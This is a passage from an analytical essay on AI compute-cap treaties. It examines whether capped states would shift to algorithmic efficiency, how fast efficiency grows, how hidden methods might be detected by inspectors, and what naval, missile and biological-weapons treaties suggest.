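new method: loss = b × C^(−β)

Setting the two equal gives the compute at which the new method matches the old one. If the old method uses C, the new one needs only C / f(C), where

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

and k is a constant. This f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain, written as a function of scale instead of a single number. If both methods improve at the same rate, α equals β, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method improves faster, the gain keeps growing. With α at 0.07 and β at 0.10, for example, the exponent is 0.3, and every tenfold increase in compute doubles the gain. A method that is 8 times as efficient at 10¹⁶ FLOP is then about 500 times as efficient at 10²².

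Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the scale of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the correction of Kaplan's rules contributed 3.7, and all the other changes together contributed 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes, which both depend on scale, make up 88 per cent of the total.

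These results all rest on extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM measurements stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline result lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Over that distance, small changes in a measured slope change the result a lot, and an earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930, twice the present figure. The 88 per cent share is more robust. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers made the difference between the slopes 25 per cent larger or smaller. The researchers also concede that LSTMs might have scaled better with as many years of tuning as Transformers have had.

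Cunningham and colleagues are less cautious, writing that the study shows conclusively that algorithmic efficiency does not multiply compute by the same factor at every scale. That seems right for the switch to Transformers, because the gap widened within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly. It is much less certain for newer methods. Gundlach and colleagues tested nothing introduced after 2023, and the gains from the later changes they did test, including every improvement to the Transformer since 2017, hardly depended on scale.

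### Progress when compute stops growing

Because some efficiency gains grow with scale, a compute cap would slow a race in algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the efficiency advantage of a series of recent Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Measured against an old LSTM, the advantage grows by about 63 per cent a year. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, it is a constant factor of two, which comes from mixture of experts. The yearly growth in the first comparison comes entirely from using a known method at larger and larger scale. If a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, developers keep the gains they already have from known methods, but those gains stop growing, and any further progress has to come from new ideas.

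In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version. Instead of simply multiplying algorithmic quality, A, by training compute, T, they suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

so that an algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to make use of it. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until T grows as well. In such a world a cap would end the race by itself, since even a brilliant discovery would be worthless to a state that obeyed the treaty.

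The real world is some way from this extreme. The strictest proposed limit on a training run, 10²⁴ FLOP, is about 75 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their gain of 3,360, and well above the small scales where they found gains of less than 100. A developer under that limit could take full advantage of the Transformer, and of any new design with a similarly steep scaling curve. This would eventually change if the cap tightened. If negotiators cut the limit to a third of its previous level each year, after four years it would be 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the scale at which the gain of 3,360 was calculated.

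The Transformer also shows that finding a method can take little compute even when most of its value appears at large scale. Its inventors used 1/25,000 of the compute that the strictest limit allows. Gundlach and colleagues worry about methods that nobody notices because they look unimpressive in small tests, or even make small models worse. Some such methods certainly exist. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time. But a state that means to stay below the cap loses nothing by missing a method that is useful only above it.

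### Whether a cap would redirect the search

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found. Compute was growing throughout the period, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that worked well in large runs, and little reason to improve small runs that would be obsolete in a year or two. Under a long-term limit, they might develop algorithms that make increasingly good use of limited compute, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. In that case, past scale dependence would be a poor guide to research under a cap.

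This fits Popp's finding that inventors of power-plant equipment worked on whatever the regulations rewarded. The idea is still a conjecture, and the appendix has no data to test it. The closest thing to a test is the work of people who already do research at small scale.

One group of them competes in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and the hardware is eight H100s, the same as in Barnett's hypothetical cap. Gundlach calculated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that the best entries are roughly thirty times as efficient as a GPT-2-style baseline. That is a gain of about 1.6 times a year over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared. But the contest began only in 2024, so the contestants put together the whole gain in about two years, presumably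 using many techniques that others had already published. The contest's founder says some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models, although the overall gains look similar in a version of GPT-2 twelve times the size.

Patel and Han (2026), in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found nearly the same rate using a different method. They chose one published training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest recipe with the newest dataset was about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, an improvement of 1.57 times per year.

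The close match between the two rates is partly luck. The speedrun keeps the training text fixed, whereas Patel and Han found that better text had contributed a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. Gundlach estimates that including data would raise the speedrun's rate to around 2.2. Still, the two studies suggest that efficiency at small scale improves by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year even when most of the money goes to large-scale work. A government programme devoted to small runs would presumably improve it faster.

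Such a programme might also work on different things. Patel and Han argue that most changes to models helped mainly by making very large runs possible, because they prevented crashes and memory shortages. A capped developer would need less of that work. It might focus instead on choosing training text, which matters more for small models because they have less capacity to waste on bad material. A team can also test a new selection with little compute. The gains from better selection may not last, since most of the collections Patel and Han compared are drawn from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve it. That suggests a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns, as happened with energy patents.

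### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A state short of compute could try hiring more researchers to design better experiments. Whether that works depends on how easily researchers can substitute for experimental compute, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is near zero, the extra researchers add little because they have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

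Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for compute, using AI companies' responses to changes in the relative prices of the two. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips, but the answer matters just as much for human researchers under a compute cap. In their basic model, researchers and compute are strong substitutes. Their alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to get larger as the leading models do. With that assumption, the same data give an elasticity of substitution of about zero, which means that extra researchers can barely make up for a lack of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls the findings inconclusive.

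Earlier writers also lacked a good estimate. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a post by Epoch AI, which knew of none but noted that some dependence between inputs is common in other parts of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams random amounts of staff and compute and measure the effect. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, and how much faster with twice the chips.

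The disagreement may matter less under a training-run cap. In the alternative model, compute holds research back because experiments must grow with the models, and a cap stops that growth. Chips that can run ten experiments at 10²⁶ FLOP can run a thousand at 10²⁴. Even if researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, a state with plenty of chips would then be short of researchers, not compute. Whitfill and Wu didn't study caps, so this is an inference from their model. It doesn't apply to a cap on research compute. If the elasticity is near zero, that cap would slow research however many people a state hires.

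### How long a cut in the cap lasts

The practical question for negotiators is how quickly better algorithms cancel out a lower limit. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the time needed to offset a tenfold cut is

years = log(10) / log(r)

Published values of r differ widely, and several of the highest are recent. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale and estimated r at about 6, with a range of 1 to 50 depending on which family of models they used for comparison. They assumed that gains do not depend on scale, because they had too little data to check. In February 2026 Epoch AI published a best guess of 10 that includes post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Its author says the numbers might change from day to day.

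| Efficiency gain per year | Years to offset a tenfold cut | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 | Gundlach and colleagues at small scale, as summarized by Cunningham and colleagues |
| 1.6 | 4.9 | Gundlach, from the NanoGPT speedrun |
| 2.1 | 3.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, revised figure for 2012 to 2023 with growing compute |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Gundlach and colleagues at frontier scale, as summarized by Cunningham and colleagues |
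| 3 | 2.1 | *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, pretraining only |
| 6 | 1.3 | Ho, Denain and colleagues, from benchmark scores |
| 10 | 1.0 | Epoch AI, best guess including post-training |

These rates don't all measure the same thing. Some cover only pretraining, some leave out better data, and the lower ones come from small models. The most widely used figure, the threefold rate, assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that, without this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

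Scale dependence is a reason to choose a row with a slower rate, because part of the historical progress came from growing compute and would end under a cap. But a faster rate may suit a developer who is offsetting a cut, because it is only regaining performance that it or someone else has already reached. That is easier than reaching a new level, since developers know the goal is attainable and can train on the outputs of models built under the old limit. MIRI's much higher rates of 16 to 60 come from measuring this kind of catching up. If a treaty left the older models in use, developers would probably offset the first cut quickly, perhaps within a year or two, and later cuts more slowly.

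The assumed rate of efficiency growth matters a great deal for a tightening cap. Suppose negotiators assume that efficiency triples each year and cut the limit to a third each year to match. If efficiency really grows 1.5-fold a year, the effective compute of the largest legal run halves every year, and the treaty is far harsher than anyone agreed to. If it grows tenfold, effective compute more than triples each year despite the cuts. Tadepalli (2026) faced the same problem in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which studies whether AI research could become self-accelerating. Estimates of efficiency growth differed by an order of magnitude, which added more uncertainty to his answer than all his other inputs combined.

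People at the leading companies are best placed to narrow the range, and Cunningham and colleagues list how fast efficiency is growing inside those companies among the biggest unknowns. Outsiders can see that efficiency differs widely between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed to reach a given capability differed between developers by a factor of up to 61, while the improvements they all shared amounted to a factor of only 7.5.

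## How well algorithmic progress can be hidden

The argument's fourth premise is that states can hide algorithmic progress from one another. Whether that is true depends on what "hide" means. A company that wants to keep a training method secret usually also wants to sell products that use it. A government programme has nothing to sell, so it could presumably conceal more.

A developer can hide a method from the public by not publishing it. Hiding it from rival governments is harder, because they have spies and can hire people who know the method, but a state gains a lead only if its rivals don't find out. A method is best hidden when even inspectors who visit laboratories and question the staff can't establish whether it exists. A foreign intelligence service may know plenty of unpublished methods, but if it learned of one from a spy, it may be unable to prove that the method exists without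 exposing the spy. A state with no secret methods may also be unable to prove that it has none.

### Ideas compared with chips and missiles

Large AI clusters are hard to miss. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the leading one in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew as much power as 250,000 households. But the paper estimates that its search of public sources found only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Inspectors with access to sales records could find much more.

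An algorithmic idea is easy to store and carry. Barnett notes that the files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a description of the method that produced them may need only a few pages. A state caught with undeclared missiles can destroy them while inspectors watch, but Barnett thinks it may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy of a trained model. Proving that it has erased a method that researchers remember must be even harder. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse.

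Ideas are also easier to store than missiles, which need maintenance and eventually wear out. A state could develop better training methods during a treaty, leave them unused, and apply them all on the day it withdrew. That would shorten its breakout time, the time it would need to build the systems the treaty forbids. The main risk of waiting is that rivals may discover the same methods.

However, ideas are only part of an efficiency lead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also lists good datasets, stronger models to learn from, and engineering skill. A dataset is too large to pass on in a conversation, and the skill of keeping thousands of chips busy is spread across a whole team. Ideas are therefore both the easiest part of a lead to hide from inspectors and the easiest for a rival to steal.

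### The traces that research leaves

The most detailed study of what outsiders could detect is *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) by Aaron Scher of MIRI, who also led the work on the institute's draft treaty. Scher examines how governments could check that nobody is doing research that a treaty bans, mainly by looking for traces in the computing power and people that such research needs.

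Small experiments are very hard to detect. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed no more than eight H100s. Scher considers a group of chips that small effectively undetectable, and knows of no method that could reliably find every such group. At Colossus's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, eight chips use as much electricity as ten households.

Larger tests are easier to detect. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a thousand chips about a month, since training reaches perhaps 40 per cent of their rated speed. The chips would use as much electricity as 1,250 households, which is still little for an industrial site, and Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult problem for verification. A state may not even need a secret data centre, because a training-run cap allows full-scale tests in declared ones. Inspectors will see such a run but won't learn anything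 about the method unless they also examine the code.

The number of people involved is more helpful to inspectors. Scher's estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and AI chip company employee. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme unnoticed. He also warns that researchers could move to states that refuse to cooperate with monitoring.

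The recruitment of well-known scientists may not remain a reliable sign of hidden research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A government could then run thousands of copies of a model instead of recruiting these scientists, and only the computing power would be left to detect. However, people have fewer legal and moral objections to closely monitoring AI systems than to closely monitoring researchers.

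### What inspectors could learn

Scher lists 28 mechanisms and groups them by target. He admits that five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense, but he includes them because they would give other states more confidence.

| Target | Number | Examples | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers; international search warrants | American payments to people who report securities fraud; short-notice inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
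| Declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors; signed statements from several employees | Inspectors stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978; executives' certification of company accounts |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for banned experiments; limits on which models a chip can run | Cloud providers' tools for spotting unauthorized cryptocurrency mining; digital rights management |
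| Spread of know-how | 3 | Secrecy for existing algorithms and data; limits on the spread of models that can do AI research | American law that makes nuclear weapon designs secret by default; export controls on hacking software |

To detect covert projects, Scher puts most faith in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The American securities regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A researcher who came forward could tell inspectors what a method does and how well it works, which satellite images cannot show. The precedent for inspections looks less encouraging. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

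At declared organizations, inspectors could learn much more, because they would have access to code and records. But a company's code contains the secrets it wants to protect. Scher proposes that an AI system read the code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the system had read the right code each time and that nobody had tricked it.

Under one of the mechanisms for declared chips, inspectors would review the code of training runs and look for methods that nobody had declared or published. A state that developed a better method on a small secret cluster couldn't then use it in a large declared run without the inspectors noticing. This doesn't help against a state that also trains in secret or saves the method for later. Inspectors who found a new method would also have to test how much compute it saves, perhaps at several scales, before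 anyone could adjust a tightening cap to match.

Inspectors would learn very little from measures to stop know-how from spreading, though Scher expects that securing existing algorithms and data would delay prohibited projects at first. Securing them would also prolong any lead a state had when it signed.

Inspectors could instead test finished models for capabilities that the declared compute doesn't explain. This works only if they have access to the models, and Scher warns that nobody can yet predict capabilities well from compute and other inputs. *"Secret Sauce"* shows how large the uncertainty is. The study compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimating how efficiently each turned compute into a score on one broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After adjustment for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were still 41 times as efficient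 as those at the 10th. A secret tenfold improvement could easily go unnoticed in a spread that wide. Inspectors who knew the exact compute and training data would face less uncertainty, since the study used rough estimates for many commercial models.

All of this assumes that the treaty restricts research. If it only caps compute, developing a better algorithm is legal. An employee who revealed one would be leaking a trade or state secret rather than reporting a violation, and inspectors would have no grounds for a search. Most of Scher's mechanisms would then have no legal basis, and states could hide their methods without breaking any rule.

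### How methods leak

Methods also spread without inspectors, because researchers who change employers remember what worked and often which expensive experiments failed. The effect on rivalry between states depends on whether researchers cross borders, and fewer now move to the United States, the country with the most AI talent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with a drop of 80 per cent in the last year. Methods may therefore keep spreading quickly between companies in California while taking longer to reach or leave China.

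Spies can uncover some of the progress that developers try to hide. Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state, and he describes algorithmic secrets as small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. A military programme would presumably guard its methods better, but it would also attract more spies if a compute cap had made algorithms the main thing left to compete over.

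Released models also leak information, even if they show only that a new approach works. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months later. OpenAI had worked on the method for some time before the release.

Rivals can also distil a released model by training on its answers, which gives them some of its capability but doesn't reveal how its developer achieved it. Governments have begun to treat this as a security problem, and the Trump administration has announced a crackdown on Chinese firms that distil American models, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev. A secret government model would give rivals no answers to train on and no hint that a new approach had worked.

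### Companies publish less

Publication used to be the quickest way for methods to spread, but it has become less reliable. Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind now holds back certain papers for six months and requires several approvals before publication. The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). If Google chose six months because a method keeps most of its commercial value for roughly that long, it doesn't expect many secrets to last for years. But the embargo covers only papers that eventually appear, and the most valuable methods may never be published.

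The newsletter Analytics Drift reports Stanford figures that also suggest developers are disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 were released without training code. The training code figure is more relevant here because the index covers many subjects besides algorithms.

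AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, led only one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025, according to a study described in an article reposted on the blog (Roughly) Daily. This is weaker evidence of secrecy than it looks, because many of these companies build products on other developers' models and may have no new training methods to publish. The study also found that Chinese firms consistently published more papers than American ones, which fits the openness that Jin and colleagues saw in China under the export controls.

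### Governments have begun to guard AI know-how

China's government may be ending that openness. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. Officials later met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) cites a source who said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national security offence. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that the talks also covered restrictions on sending training data abroad and on foreign downloads of model weights.

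On 16 October, China published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities. A compute cap would encourage developers to train small models with unusually efficient methods. The parameter limit would miss such models, so the rule on capabilities would have to cover them.

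The draft leaves two large gaps. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Foreigners could therefore go on using Chinese models and learning from their answers. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, which is sensible because nobody can withdraw a published idea.

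It isn't clear how strictly China will apply any of this. The public comment period on the draft closed only in mid-November. At a conference in Shanghai earlier that year, Chinese AI leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

The United States has also intervened, though mainly to control access to finished models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time and temporarily disabled both models for everyone.

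Even without a compute cap, these governments were already treating AI know-how as a national asset while they could still compete by building data centres. They would probably guard it more closely once a treaty took that option away.

### Months or years

Evidence from companies suggests that most leads are short. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2024 and 2025 which found that cheaper open-weight models often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. Scher estimates that the knowledge available from the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Stanford HAI describes the leading models of 2026 as nearly indistinguishable, even though their developers disclose less than before.

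But a company can match the performance of a rival's model without learning how the rival trained it. Today a company with methods a third as efficient as its rival's can catch up by using three times as much compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so at that pace catching up takes around eight months. A cap would prevent a company already training at the limit from catching up this way, so secret methods could give a longer lead than the gaps between today's models suggest.

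*"Secret Sauce"* also found signs that efficiency advantages last. It estimated a single advantage for each developer over the whole study period of about two and a half years, and concluded that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. By its estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but these estimates are so imprecise that the true advantage could be nothing at all. The study also excludes reasoning models, where DeepSeek caught up so quickly.

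Nobody outside government knows how long a classified AI method would stay secret, but cryptography offers a well-documented case. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method in 1977, and it became known as RSA. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret for 24 years, until 1997, but its lead over outsiders lasted only four years.

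AI has far more researchers than cryptography had in the 1970s, and many of them work on the same problems, so rediscovery should usually be faster. A reasonable guess is that a method used in a commercial product would give a lead of four months to a year, and that a well-guarded government programme could stay ahead for one to three years. A much longer lead would require an idea that tens of thousands of researchers failed to find.

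A state could also stay ahead even if none of its secrets lasted long. Suppose rivals learn each method a year after its discovery, and the state keeps making discoveries at the same rate. It will then always be a year ahead. If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, a lead of T years multiplies effective compute by

advantage = r^T

| Efficiency gain per year | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
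|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, even two years of secrecy would equal little more than a doubling of compute. At the commonly used rate of threefold a year, a two-year lead would let a state that obeyed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP train models nearly as strong as those its rivals could train with 10²⁵ FLOP.

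## Earlier treaties that limited quantity and left quality free

Some earlier treaties limited the number or size of a state's weapons but not their quality. A compute cap would similarly limit FLOP but leave developers free to improve their algorithms. The earlier treaties offer some evidence on whether limiting quantity pushes rivals to improve quality.

*Arms Races*, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), distinguishes quantitative races, in which each side adds more of the weapons it already has, from qualitative races, in which each side replaces its weapons with better ones. Huntington compared a quantitative race to a marathon, which the richer and more determined state usually wins, and a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each with a new start. Innovation favours the weaker state, at least for a time, because a new kind of weapon makes the old kind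 less useful, and the leading state has more of the old kind.

His best example is the French navy of the 1850s, which had far fewer ships than Britain's. France launched a powerful steam battleship in 1850, two years before Britain had one to match it, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam battleships. France then turned to armoured ships, and in May 1861 it had 15 built or under construction against Britain's 7. But Britain had more industry, and by 1866 it led 19 to 13.

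Huntington thought an agreement on numbers "tends to channel competition into qualitative areas", and he welcomed this. A race in numbers takes a growing share of a country's people and money, until war may seem better than continuing the race. A race in quality mostly replaces old weapons with new ones, and British naval spending fell while armoured ships were replacing wooden ones. He also thought governments could control numbers much more easily than scientific discovery.

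Huntington offered little evidence, however, that treaties cause the shift from numbers to quality. Britain and France made that shift without a treaty, and he considered it the natural tendency wherever states can innovate. Rivals that improve their weapons after signing a limit on numbers might therefore have done so anyway.

### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a naval treaty in Washington in February 1922. Its preamble, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" among the treaty's aims. The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers. It also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, according to the lecture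 *On the General Board of the Navy*. A navy could build as many cruisers as it liked until 1930, when a second treaty, signed in London, set totals for the smaller ships of the three largest navies.

| Type of ship (year of limit) | United States, thousand tons | Britain, thousand tons | Japan, thousand tons | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525 | 525 | 315 | 60% |
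| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135 | 135 | 81 | 60% |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches (1930) | 180 | 146.8 | 108.4 | 60% |
| Other cruisers (1930) | 143.5 | 192.2 | 100.5 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150 | 150 | 105.5 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52.7 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 100% |

The first treaty changed which cruisers navies built. Several countries were already building fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credits the Washington conference with creating the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. Negotiators chose that limit largely because Britain wanted to keep its Hawkins-class cruisers, which were close to it. Other navies then treated the maximum as the standard size.

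When the London treaty limited these heavy cruisers, Japan and the United States built equally large ships with fifteen smaller guns. Japan designed its Mogami class to take 8-inch guns later, and fitted them after the treaties had lapsed.

The treaty affected aircraft carriers even more directly. As published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), it let each navy convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States and Japan both did so, and probably got large carriers sooner than they would have without a treaty.

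A limit in tons also rewards designers who get more fighting power out of each ton, much as a limit in FLOP rewards algorithmic efficiency. Japan took this furthest. The London treaty exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons, so Japan built torpedo boats just below that size and armed them like larger ships. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, was top-heavy and capsized in a storm in 1934. The navy then found that many of its other ships had the same flaw, and had to rebuild them.

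Japan's best-known answer to having fewer ships was the torpedo, which let a small ship sink a battleship. NavWeaps, a site on naval weapons, describes a plan in which submarines and raiding ships would first wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. Fast battleships, cruisers and destroyers would then attack it at night, and the main battle fleet would finish the fight at dawn.

The night attack needed a very long-range torpedo. Japanese engineers achieved that range by burning fuel in pure oxygen instead of compressed air, which is mostly useless nitrogen. Oxygen explodes easily on contact with oil, so a team under Captain Kishimoto machined and cleaned the fuel lines with great care (The Tides of History, 2019). The engine started on ordinary air and switched to oxygen once it was running. The navy named the weapon the Type 93 in 1933 and adopted it in November 1935. It could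 travel about 20 kilometres at 48 knots, several times as far as an American torpedo at a similar speed. At Tassafaronga in November 1942, eight Japanese destroyers sank one American heavy cruiser and crippled three others in a night battle, losing only one destroyer.

Japan clearly gained from this work, but the treaties were only part of the reason for it. Japanese destroyers had already opened the war against Russia in 1904 with a night torpedo attack. The oxygen project grew partly out of a report from Britain, which had plenty of battleships. According to WW2DB, an online database of the Second World War, a Japanese attaché returned from London in 1926 with news that the British had developed an oxygen torpedo. Japan would also have had fewer battleships than the United States without any treaty, because its economy was much smaller. The treaties made that gap official and stopped Japan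 from trying to close it by building more battleships, which made the torpedo a better investment.

### SALT I and multiple warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, SALT I, in Moscow in May 1972. It froze the number of missile launchers for five years. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) lists the ceilings as 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine missiles for the United States, and 1,607 land-based and 740 submarine missiles for the Soviet Union.

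The agreement didn't limit accuracy or the number of warheads on each missile. American engineers had learned to fit several warheads to one missile and aim each at a different target. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, deputy to the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, calculated that the 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads. The larger Soviet force carried 3,700.

SALT I can't have caused the American turn to multiple warheads. President Johnson authorized the programme in January 1965, and the first test flight took place in August 1968. The freeze on launchers didn't constrain the United States either. *Special SALT BriefNotes*, a set of American briefing notes from May 1972, says that the government had no plans for more land-based launchers and that the new warheads would roughly double the effective size of the Minuteman force. The freeze may have constrained the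 Soviet Union, which was still building launchers, but the notes also say that its leaders may not have intended to build more than the freeze allowed.

Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". He wanted to ban multiple warheads while neither side had them. President Nixon and Kissinger wanted the warheads, but Congress was pressing for a ban, so in April 1970 they proposed one that the Soviet Union was sure to reject. It required inspections on Soviet territory, and it banned testing and deployment but not production, which would have suited the United States because it had nearly finished its tests. The Soviet Union, which had not begun testing, replied with a proposal to ban production and deployment but allow testing.

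In *Competitive Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer (2022) argues that American leaders used arms control talks partly to steer nuclear competition towards areas of American advantage. His earlier article, *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018), quotes the defence secretary Melvin Laird, who told Nixon that the United States could keep ahead under SALT I by making its missiles more accurate "at a very small price". Maurer sees the same approach in the missile defence treaty signed at the same summit as SALT I. It held Soviet defences to a level that Congress was willing to match, while American engineers went on testing better ones.

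In *Arms Control Among Rivals*, Maurer (2021) draws on this history to advise the United States to refuse limits where it has a decisive lead, seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and concede the advantage where it doesn't want to compete. A government strong in AI research could follow the same advice by accepting a compute cap and refusing any limit on algorithms.

Kieninger and Maurer largely agree about the motive but not about the result. Kieninger calls the decision to protect multiple warheads a mistake. The Soviet Union began testing its own in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Soviet missiles were larger, so each could carry more warheads. By April 1973 Kissinger was warning Nixon that unlimited Soviet deployment could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage.

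Maurer accepts that the size of Soviet missiles generally offset American improvements for a while. He puts more weight on later treaties, especially START I in 1991, which made the Soviet Union dismantle half of its heavy missiles. But START I came nineteen years after SALT I, and the Soviet Union was by then close to collapse, so the treaty is weak evidence of whether the gamble of 1972 was wise.

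The Soviet recovery also suggests that a cap may favour talent only temporarily. Fitting several warheads to each missile multiplied the value of large missiles, just as a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute. The United States gained while it alone had the technology, but once both countries had it, the Soviet Union gained more because its missiles were larger. Similarly, a state with abundant compute that learned a rival's method could apply it to all the chips that a training-run cap left free.

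### The Biological Weapons Convention and Biopreparat

The closest precedent for hidden laboratory research is the Biological Weapons Convention, a ban that opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention sets no numerical limits and has no inspection system. Its central ban doesn't mention research, so a laboratory may study plague to make a vaccine.

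The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then broke it on a huge scale. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Behind that cover, its institutes worked on more dangerous germs, including antibiotic-resistant strains. At its height it employed tens of thousands of people.

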